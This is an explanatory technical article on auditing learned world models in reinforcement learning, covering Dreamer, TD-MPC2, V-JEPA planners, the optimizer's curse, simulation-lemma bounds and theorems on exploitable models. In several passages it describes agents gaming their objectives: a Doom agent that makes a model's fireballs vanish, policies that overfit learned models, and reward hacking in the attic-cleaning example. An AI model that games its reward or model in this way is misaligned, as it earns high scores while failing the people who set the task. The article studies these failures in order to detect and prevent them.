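# Auditing the World Model When an AI's Objective Is Evaluated Inside It

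## How an agent scores outcomes inside its own model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act in an environment so as to collect reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step that represents how well the task is going, and the agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Many agents learn a policy by trial and error alone. Others also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from a given situation and action. These agents can run a course of action through the model before trying it. This produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of future states that the model generates without contact with the real environment.

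Imagined experience is useful in robotics mainly because real experience is slow to gather and can break things. But its quality depends on the model's accuracy. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this problem model bias: when the learned dynamics are inaccurate, long rollouts drift away from the real environment and the policy can learn to exploit the errors. Auditing a world model means testing its predictions, which matters most when the agent's objective is evaluated on those predictions alone.

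Something has to turn a predicted state into a number. In many systems this is a reward head, a learned component that reads a predicted state and outputs a reward. A policy's value is the total reward it can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

Running the policy in the world model gives its predicted value, and running it in the real environment gives its true value. Optimization raises the predicted value, but the designer wants a high true value. A gap between the two can be harmless, since a model that overrates every policy by ten points still ranks the best policy first. Errors become a problem when they change the order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another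 while the real environment ranks them the other way round. In practice, model exploitation means choosing behaviour that scores well in the world model because the model is wrong about it.

Consider a robot arm instructed to put a cup on a shelf. For each movement under consideration, the world model predicts where the cup will end up, and the objective gives the movement a high score if that predicted position is on the shelf. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup released half over the edge will stay put, that release gets a high score. The arm carries it out and the cup falls, even though the scoring rule worked as written.

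### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

The Dreamer agents, developed largely at Google DeepMind, do their optimizing before they act. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes the third generation, DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each image or sensor reading into a compact code. A recurrent network carries memory from step to step, and a dynamics predictor uses that memory to predict the next code without using the next image. The memory and code together form the model state, which is the reward head's only input.

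Practice then runs as follows. The system takes a starting point from recorded experience. An actor network, which is the policy, picks an action; the model predicts the next state; the reward head scores it; and the cycle repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come beyond the horizon. The actor learns to choose actions that raise the return

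$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\,[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}]$$

where r is the predicted reward, c the predicted signal that the episode continues, v the critic's estimate, and λ a fixed weight between trusting the critic now and following the rollout further. Everything on the right-hand side apart from the two constants comes out of a network. Real rewards enter indirectly: the world model trains on replayed real experience, and the critic also trains on real trajectories from the same store, at a lower weight than the imagined ones. When the agent acts, the actor picks its action directly, with no lookahead.

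In the cup task, the arm would practise many imagined placements, and the reward head would reward those that seemed to end with a cup on a shelf. If the model is wrong about how cups behave at the shelf's edge, this practice can train the arm to habitually release them half over it.

Dreamer 4 goes further, because its policy learns without interacting with the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They first trained the world model on video and actions, then added a policy head and a reward head, and finally froze the main network and improved the policy on imagined rollouts alone. They then tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found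 a diamond in 0.7%. The best agent trained by imitation, which was built on a pre-trained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. So policies trained this way do carry over to the real game, though they rarely complete the long chain of steps needed to find a diamond.

### Searching for actions at decision time

A planner leaves the optimizing until it has to act. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested on 104 simulated control tasks, also encodes the current observation, predicts later states in that code and has a reward head. At every decision it samples a batch of action sequences, each H steps long, rolls each one through the model, and gives it the score

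$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_{t+h},a_{t+h}) + \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H},a_{t+H})$$

Here z is the predicted state, R is the reward head, and Q is a learned estimate of all the reward the agent will receive after the plan ends. The planner shifts its sampling towards the action sequences that scored well and samples again. After a fixed number of rounds, it executes only the first action, observes the result, and plans again.

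Other planners have no reward head. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner for robot arms that takes a photograph as its goal. A frozen video encoder turns the photograph into a grid of numerical features. A predictor, trained on about 62 hours of robot-arm video, estimates the features of the camera image after a candidate movement. The score is the distance between the two sets of features, and smaller is better. For the cup task, an operator would supply a picture of the cup on the shelf, and the planner would look for movements whose predicted outcome resembles it, without explicitly representing the cup's position.

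Assran and colleagues ran the system on two real robot arms in laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and completed pick-and-place with a cup in 80%, using two intermediate goal pictures for the longer task. The gripper missed the cup's rim when the chosen movements were not accurate enough. The search was fairly thorough, with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, but it took 16 seconds to compute each action.

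Both designs are currently used. *WoVR+* (2026) improves robot policies through imagined interaction and includes tests on real robots. *Dream to Remember* (2026) takes its imagined reward from a frozen classifier that detects whether a predicted state satisfies the task. The researchers did not train such a reward for another world model in the same work because they judged that model too inaccurate to optimize a policy inside. Among the planners, *RoboJEPA* (2026) searches in the same kind of feature space as V-JEPA 2-AC, and *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) works with TD-MPC's model for robot control. The designs differ more in how they use the model than in the type of model. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026), for example, applies one type of model to planning in Flappy Bird and to imagination training in Atari Boxing.

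### What corrects a wrong score

Before the arm moves, the score depends only on the model's own outputs. Any correction comes from the next camera image, which shows the cup on the floor.

How the agent uses that image depends on the system. A planner starts its next search from it, so the search no longer begins with the cup on the shelf. This corrects the starting point but doesn't change the model. In the robot planner of *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the encoder and the predictor stay fixed throughout deployment, so the planner would make the same mistake about edges with the next cup. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 do update the model, by storing new experience and continuing to train on it. Dreamer 4 doesn't update its model with new experience while its policy learns. World-VLA-Loop, a robot system covered in the survey *Reading,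 Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), feeds rollouts from the updated policy back into its world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

Even a clear failure may reveal little about its cause. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's shortfall from the best achievable return into two parts. The first is the shortfall that would remain if the same decision procedure could plan in the true environment, and the second is the effect of giving it the learned model instead. The paper then constructs a family of two-step environments in which the shortfall ranges from entirely the first part to entirely the second. The record of what happens is identical across the family, however many episodes the agent plays, so watching the agent cannot show which part is to blame. The model may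 even be exactly right about every action the agent takes, with all the uncertainty confined to actions it never tries.

If a robot arm has two shelves available but its model wrongly predicts that the upper one is out of reach, it will always use the lower one. Its predictions about the lower shelf will all come true. Because the arm never tries the upper shelf, the error can persist for as long as the arm is in use.

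### Three ways for a score to be wrong

The half-over release is a dynamics error because the model predicts the wrong future and the objective scores that future correctly. V-JEPA 2-AC has a real dynamics error. The system has to infer from a single camera which way the arm will move, and when the robot's base is out of view, the image doesn't show enough to determine the direction. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well across their experiments.

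A reading error can occur even when the prediction is perfect. The model might correctly predict a cup standing just in front of the shelf, but the features of that scene might still be close to those of the goal photograph. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of error from bad dynamics by computing the goal score from images recorded by a robot arm in simulated manipulation tasks, then checking how well the score tracks the gripper's real distance from its goal. No prediction is involved, so any mismatch comes from the reading. The rank correlation was between 0.35 and 0.53, depending on the camera, for a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1. It was between 0.79 and 0.89 for the paper's own system, which tracks where objects are in the image and scores how far they must move.

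The paper's own planner succeeded in 86% of trials overall, compared with 35% for the V-JEPA 2.1 planner, even though the latter had help from the true target position while the gripper was far away. Dynamics also mattered, since changing only the predictor, with the old features and the old score, raised success from 35% to 58%.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put the two kinds of error into a single bound. For deterministic environments, and under smoothness assumptions, the gap between a policy's predicted and true value is at most

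$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma\, m L_r}{1-\gamma\, m L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right)$$

where m is short for 1 + L_π, the two ε terms are the largest errors of the reward model and of the predicted next state, and the terms L_r, L_π and L_f cap how sharply the reward, the policy and the dynamics respond to a change in their inputs. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and the other two set to 1, the multipliers come to 10 for the reward error and 180 for the dynamics error. The difference arises because a wrong state becomes the input to the next prediction, whereas a wrong reward is simply added to the total. These are worst cases, and usually far too pessimistic: across 525 test configurations the median gap was about one sixty-fifth of the bound.

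The bound treats overrating and underrating alike, but an objective-favouring error leans towards higher scores because the objective influenced how the model was formed. If engineers train the arm's model mostly on recordings in which the cup ended up on the shelf, for example, the model will tend to predict that cups end up on shelves. Dreamer 4's designers guarded against this error. Half of their training data consisted of clips that accomplish one of the tasks, and they used those clips to teach the policy what to do but kept them out of the dynamics training "to avoid optimistic generations". They also designed the network so that information about the current task cannot affect the prediction of future frames.

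More practice does not remove this kind of bias. Timor and colleagues show that random reward errors that average to zero leave the direction of learning correct on average, and that the extra noise shrinks as rollouts accumulate. A systematic bias in the reward can remain however many rollouts are averaged. Their proof concerns the reward model, but an optimistic dynamics model raises the same worry because it generates every imagined rollout.

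### Self-checks and independent audits

A self-check uses the world model itself to estimate the model's error. One common method is to train several copies of a component and measure how much they disagree. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) does this with an ensemble of reward heads to capture uncertainty during imagined rollouts. *Second Thoughts* (2026) needs no extra copies. It compares a proposed plan with repeated rollouts of the action sequence the actor would otherwise have followed, all from the same model state, and uses the comparison to decide when the planner should intervene. In a controlled comparison on precision manipulation, success averaged 53% with this method and 32% when the agent always followed the planner's proposed plan.

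Self-checks take little compute and, on that evidence, are worth having, but they miss errors that all the copies share. Five reward heads trained on the same recordings may all wrongly predict that the cup is safe, and their agreement would look the same as if they were right.

An independent audit uses evidence or a checker that the agent's objective did not shape. Hafner and colleagues ran a modest one on Dreamer 4. A person used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. Because the person chose the actions, the trial did not depend on the policy's preferences.

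Zhu and colleagues propose a rule under which an agent follows its world model's suggestion only when the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the model's error. They set that bound using outside evidence, from cases in which the true result is known. They applied the rule to language models making software tool calls. With Llama-3.1-8B, average task success across three benchmarks was 63% without a world model, 51% when the agent always followed the world model, and 92% under the rule.

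A comparison of predictions with real outcomes may not be independent of the planner. *DINO-WM* (2024), which describes an earlier feature-space planner, compares the model's imagined images with the real ones after the planned actions have run. This comparison provides real evidence, but only about plans that the planner picked for their scores. For the arm with the cup, an audit would also have to include releases that the planner would never choose, at the edge of the lower shelf and on the upper one.

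## Why searching for the best plan magnifies model errors

Suppose a planner has 100 candidate plans, and its world model predicts a value for each. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the true values, so its predictions are too low as often as they are too high. Even so, the plan with the highest prediction is, on average, predicted to be worth about 3.5 but actually worth about 1.8.

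To see why, write s for the standard deviation of the errors. A prediction is a true value plus an error, so the predictions have standard deviation √(1+s²). The formula in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) puts the lowest and highest of 100 normal draws 5.015 standard deviations apart on average. By symmetry, the highest is about 2.51 above the mean, and the winning plan's predicted value is

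$$2.51\,\sqrt{1+s^2}$$

Only part of this is real. When true values and errors are normal and independent, a fraction 1/(1+s²) of any prediction is true value on average, and the rest is error. The winning plan's true value is therefore

$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With s = 1, these formulas give the winning plan a predicted value of 3.5 and a true value of 1.8. Doubling the error to s = 2 raises the predicted value to 5.6 and lowers the true value to 1.1. With a perfect model, the search would have found a plan worth 2.5.

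A wider search increases the overestimate. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the highest of a million draws is 4.87 standard deviations above the mean.

| Plans searched | Error deviation | Predicted value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
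| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The wider search does find better plans, but the gap between promise and result grows along with them.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. When the options are equally good, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten.

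The result doesn't depend on normal distributions or independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen plan and b the plan that is truly best, and write v for a true value and v̂ for its estimate. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The left inequality holds because no plan is truly worth more than b, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than c. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

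Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, disappointment averages 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave the average disappointment at one standard deviation as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced this to a simulation error and published a correction.

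Disappointment also shrinks when the plans share their errors, because search magnifies the part of the error that differs from plan to plan. If a robot's model underestimates the weight of a cup, it may overrate every way of lifting the cup by a similar amount and still rank the best one highest.

Rerunning the same plan through the model doesn't average out this part of the error, because a fixed model that is wrong about a particular release of the cup will be wrong about it every time.

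### When the top-scoring plan is the wrong choice

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse makes a naive estimate of the outcome too high, but the choice itself may be sound. This is true of the 100 plans above, because correcting for the curse would multiply every prediction by the same fraction and leave their order unchanged.

When a model predicts some plans more accurately than others, the plan with the highest predicted value may not have the highest expected value. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's errors are independent of them and also normal with mean 0, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for a familiar grip and 2 for an unfamiliar one. If the model predicts a value of 2 for the familiar grip and 3 for the unfamiliar one, the familiar grip is worth 2/1.25 = 1.6 on average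 and the unfamiliar one 3/5 = 0.6. A planner that compares only the raw predictions picks the unfamiliar grip.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate in this way before choosing. This removes the optimizer's curse if the assumed distributions are right, but Ben-Haim asks where those distributions come from. With a learned model, there is the least evidence about errors on the plans that need the largest adjustment.

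The shape of the error distribution also matters. If errors are normally distributed, a very high prediction usually reflects both a good plan and a favourable error. If errors are occasionally enormous, a very high prediction is more likely to come from one huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a version of this for errors that are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than it does. As the threshold for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options falls toward what picking at random would give.

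### What happens in actual planners

The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", because searching for high predictions leads it to the model's optimistic mistakes. Consistent with this, *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that a frozen predictor's rankings were uninformative for plans that a gradient-based search had optimized against it. The predictor's rankings still distinguished good plans from bad ones when a separate goal-conditioned component proposed the plans. So a model may be useful for evaluating plans that were not optimized against it.

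More search can still help. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested planners on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into position. Planning once, with a search over 9,000 action sequences, succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 36% for replanning with smaller searches totalling 1,920. When both used the same total amount of search, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52. In a maze task, however, replanning did better with less search, succeeding 90% of the time compared with 77% for planning once.

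After a wide search, the planner did about as well executing another of the surviving candidates as executing its top-scoring one. Selection may have left differences in score that were mostly error, but the surviving candidates may also have been very similar.

Some planners fail because they search too little. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a planner's learned dynamics with the true environment but kept the same score and search budget. Performance barely improved, and on one task it fell. The paper attributes the remaining failures to the search, which didn't find the good plans within its budget.

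*Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes a method from machine translation for telling search errors from model errors, which is to score a known good answer with the model. If that answer scores higher than the one the search found, the search missed it. If it scores lower, the error is in the model, and a bigger search won't help.

### The simulation lemma

The optimizer's curse concerns averages. A guarantee has to limit the error for every policy, including whichever one the search picks. The standard result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward, and δ the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If a cup stays put with probability 0.90 and the model predicts 0.93, the misplaced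 share is 0.03. For every policy π,

$$|J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where J is the policy's value and γ the discount factor. The quantity 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of future steps that count. It is also the largest total reward possible. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, so a model with perfect rewards and only 1% of its probability misplaced gets a bound of 99 out of a possible 100. At 2% the bound is 198, which rules out nothing.

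Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the old bound is so loose. Its proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the predicted and true distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)^t remains after t steps. This leads to the bound

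$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

which is about 50 for the 1% model and 66 for the 2% model. No smaller bound can hold in general. Imagine a gripper that earns one point for each step it keeps hold of a cup. The model predicts that it never slips, but it really has a 1% chance of dropping the cup for good at each step. The predicted value is 100 and the true value about 50.

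The lemma covers all policies at once, so it holds however hard the planner searches. It also limits the loss from trusting the model. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound. In the 1% example, twice the bound is almost the whole range of possible values, so the guarantee is nearly useless. At γ = 0.9, the same model has a bound of 0.83, so the loss is at most 1.7 out of 10.

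### Reversed rankings

A limit on the size of the errors doesn't settle whether the model puts policies in the right order. That is the subject of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, whose definition of an exploitable model requires, in symbols, two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

A policy here gives a probability for each action in each state. The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains a policy and all the policies that differ from it by small changes in those probabilities. In any such set, the model and the environment rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank every pair the same way or either the model or the environment gives all policies the same value.

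The argument compares the directions in which true value and predicted value increase. For example, a policy might have two adjustable probabilities. In the real environment, raising the first adds value at a rate of 2, and raising the second adds value at a rate of 1. The model swaps these rates. Raising the first probability slightly and lowering the second by the same amount therefore increases true value at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 and decreases predicted value at the same rate. The policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

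A similar adjustment exists wherever the two directions of steepest increase differ, so a region can be free of reversed pairs only if the directions coincide throughout it. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the paper uses this to show that if the directions coincide throughout even a small region, the model must rank all policies correctly. So a model with a reversed pair anywhere has reversed pairs in every such region.

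This is why restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help. Small changes in a policy's probabilities change its value only slightly, so the policies within any fixed margin of the optimum include a region of the required kind. The policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic also include such a region.

### How model exploitation relates to reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect reward function and badly on the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two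 rooms, although the owner would rather have those two cleaned. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the owner's ranking of two policies.

Skalse and colleagues proved the same kind of impossibility for rewards on large policy sets, but showed that it can be avoided when the set is finite. If the true reward is gradually changed into its opposite, two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. Stopping at the first tie therefore gives a reward that differs from the true one but reverses no ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem.

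That approach does not always work for world models. A reward can take any value, and a policy's value changes in proportion to it. Transition probabilities cannot be negative, must add up to one, and do not affect value proportionally. The paper gives a task with two states and three policies in which no imperfect but safe model exists. One policy earns a reward at every step, another never does, and the third earns it in only one of the states, so their ranking is the same whatever the transition probabilities are.

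The paper's summary that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" is stronger than its counterexample supports. No model can be exploitable in this task, because no model can change the order of the policies. The counterexample disproves only the general guarantee that a model can differ from the environment in its rankings without reversing any of them. A separate example in the paper does show exploitation with just two policies. One action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, another risks leaving that state permanently, and the model has the two actions swapped. Limiting the search to a short list of candidate plans therefore doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. It is still an open question which conditions would guarantee a safe imperfect model on a finite set.

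If a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse the same pair in the true environment. In the paper's construction, that reward is positive for whatever the wrongly favoured policy does more often than the other and negative for whatever it does less often. But a wrong reward can also cause reversals that no wrong model can. For example, a reward for pressing a left button and a reward for pressing a right button rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. No model of what happens after a press can produce that reversal, because the model doesn't change how often the agent presses each button.

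Auditing the reward function alone is not enough, because a correct reward combined with a wrong model can favour the same bad policy as a wrong reward.

### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Most of these reversals might be too small to matter. The proof builds them from slight adjustments and doesn't show that an optimizer would find a damaging one. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring differences in true value below some threshold ε.

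*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adopts a threshold and applies it on both sides. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy is truly better by more than ε while the model rates the other higher by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that this cannot happen if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no greater than

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

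Here H is the safe horizon, ε is the tolerated margin in total reward, and δ is again the largest share of misplaced probability for any state and action. The formula assumes that the reward function is correct.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's bound. If a model reverses the ranking of two policies, and the gap between them exceeds ε both before and after the reversal, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. The safe horizon is the horizon at which the bound on a single error equals ε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this horizon H is 11. A policy worth 11 in one model could then be worth as little as 11/1.1 = 10 in the other, a difference of ε.

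With δ = 0.0001, H rises to 101. A model a hundred times better gives only about nine times the horizon, partly because the margin stays at one point while the possible total grows from 11 to 101. If the designer instead tolerates losing a fixed share of the total, here one eleventh, the same inequality allows the better model a horizon of 1,001. Which figure is relevant depends on whether a one-point loss matters as much in a long task as in a short one.

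The relaxed definition partly supports the objection. The paper compares four models with the true dynamics of a three-state environment, with γ = 0.9 and a largest possible total reward of 10. Two of the models produce no reversals, though they misplace up to 14% and 40% of the probability. The other two came from a computer search for exploitable cases. Their largest two-sided reversals are 0.66 and 4.35, and the model with the larger reversal has the smaller δ, at 0.64 against 0.81. So some reversals are minor and others lose a large part of the achievable reward, and which kind a model has can't be determined from δ alone.

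The threshold can also exclude serious mistakes. Suppose one policy is truly better by 10 points, but the model rates the other higher by half a point. With ε = 1, this doesn't count as exploitation because the model's margin is too small, yet an agent that follows the model loses 10 points. Such a large loss is impossible within the safe horizon, but the underlying bound still allows a loss of up to 2ε, twice the threshold.

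These results cover environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always knows the current state. A robot with a camera satisfies neither condition, because its position varies continuously and one image rarely shows everything that matters. The measure δ is also a poor fit for the robot's model. If the model predicts a single next position and is off by a millimetre, it has put all its probability on the wrong state, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε. Bounds based on the distance between predicted and true states handle this case better.

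Even in a finite environment, δ reflects the model's worst prediction anywhere. A model may be perfect about the lower shelf and completely wrong about an upper shelf that the robot never uses, and the safe horizon will still be 1 + ε. Designers often keep rollouts short to limit compounding errors, without calculating a safe horizon. Certified bounds for a single decision require a limit on the error only for that decision.

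## Exploited models in games and simulated control

An early case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018; not the 2026 survey of the same name), which trained an agent for Take Cover, a scenario in the game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

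Ha and Schmidhuber trained their agent only inside a learned model of the game. To build the model, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters, and they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the parameter values that kept the agent alive longest inside the model.

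In the first experiments, the search found a policy whose movements, in some episodes, kept the model's monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball started to form, the agent could move to make it disappear. The real game doesn't have this loophole. The model had learned only from random play, so it was unreliable on the unusual movements that a search can find. The policy also took the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated that memory.

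Ha and Schmidhuber remedied this by making the model more random. It assigns probabilities to a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely it samples from them. The researchers trained policies at five temperatures, then tested them over 100 episodes of the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
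| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

Anyone choosing by the score in the model would have picked the policy trained at temperature 0.10, which did slightly worse than random play. This failure differs from the vanishing fireballs because at that temperature the model's monsters don't fire, no matter what the agent does. Almost any policy therefore gets the top score, and the search has nothing to learn from. By the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a model that gives every policy the same value isn't exploitable.

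Raising the temperature makes tricks less dependable, because moves that suppress a fireball in one run may not do so in the next. If the temperature is too high, the imagined game becomes too hard to learn from, and the score in the real game falls again at a temperature of 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber identified 1.15 as the best setting from results in the real game, not from anything inside the model, so their remedy relied on an independent audit.

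### Training on several models at once

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in simulated robots. When they trained a simulated swimmer with a single learned model, its predicted performance rose during policy training while its real performance fell. Checking the model on held-out data, the usual protection against overfitting, wasn't enough. That check only tests accuracy in situations like the recorded ones, and policy training moves towards situations the recordings rarely cover.

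Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, uses several models and repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment, usually for 3,000 steps, and store what happens.
2. Train all the models on the stored data. They differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the training examples.
3. Generate imagined rollouts, picking a model at random to predict each step.
4. Update the policy on these rollouts, with a limit on how far each update can change it.
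5. After every five updates, count the models in which the policy has improved. Continue while the share is above 70%, and go back to the first step if it stays lower for 25 updates.

A different model may predict each step, so a trick that relies on one model's error rarely lasts. With five models, the chance that a particular one predicts all of the next three steps is (1/5)³, or 0.8%. Performance improved as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20. ME-TRPO matched the best model-free methods with about a hundredth of the real data.

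Averaging the models' predictions at each step worked less well. The average acts as one fixed model, and the policy still overfitted to it on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried replacing the vote in the fifth step with the policy's real performance. The agent learned less well, even though real performance should be the better test. The rule was so cautious that the agent explored too little to collect the data the models needed. Letting an agent try a mistaken plan is an easy way to correct its model in simulation, but it may not be easy with a physical robot.

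### Starting short rollouts from real states

Even an ensemble accumulates errors over a long rollout. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble with much shorter rollouts. Their algorithm, MBPO, stores the real states the agent visits. It repeatedly draws some of them at random, runs the current policy from each for k imagined steps, and trains the policy on the results. Rollouts can be short even when a task lasts 1,000 steps, because their starting points are spread over the whole task.

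The choice of k is a trade-off. The stored states come from earlier policies, so very short rollouts partly reflect what those policies did. Longer ones reflect the current policy better but contain more model error. Janner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's true value, which simplifies to

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\varepsilon_m\right]$$

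Here J_branch is the value under these short rollouts, and r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_π is an upper bound on how much the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data. ε_m is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes when the current policy acts.

Adding a step to a rollout of length k lowers the first term in the brackets by γ^k ε_π and raises the second by ε_m. A longer rollout therefore improves the bound as long as

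$$\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$$

With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.02 and ε_m = 0.018, the best length is 11 steps. If the model's error is larger than the change in the policy, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

An earlier version of the bound always gave zero as the best rollout length, because it assumed that the model's error grows by twice the change in the policy. When Janner and colleagues measured the error, it grew more slowly for models trained on more data. That gave them a reason to use the model, but they still chose the rollout length by experiment. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. A fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit, 200 steps did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

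On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance the same learning method reached in 3 million steps without a model.

Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly by comparing a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. On Hopper the two were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns, whereas exploitation would have produced overestimates. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

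### Penalizing uncertain predictions

ME-TRPO and MBPO keep collecting real data, so a policy that exploits an error eventually produces the evidence against it. Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, dealt with this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

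where u is the model's estimated error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

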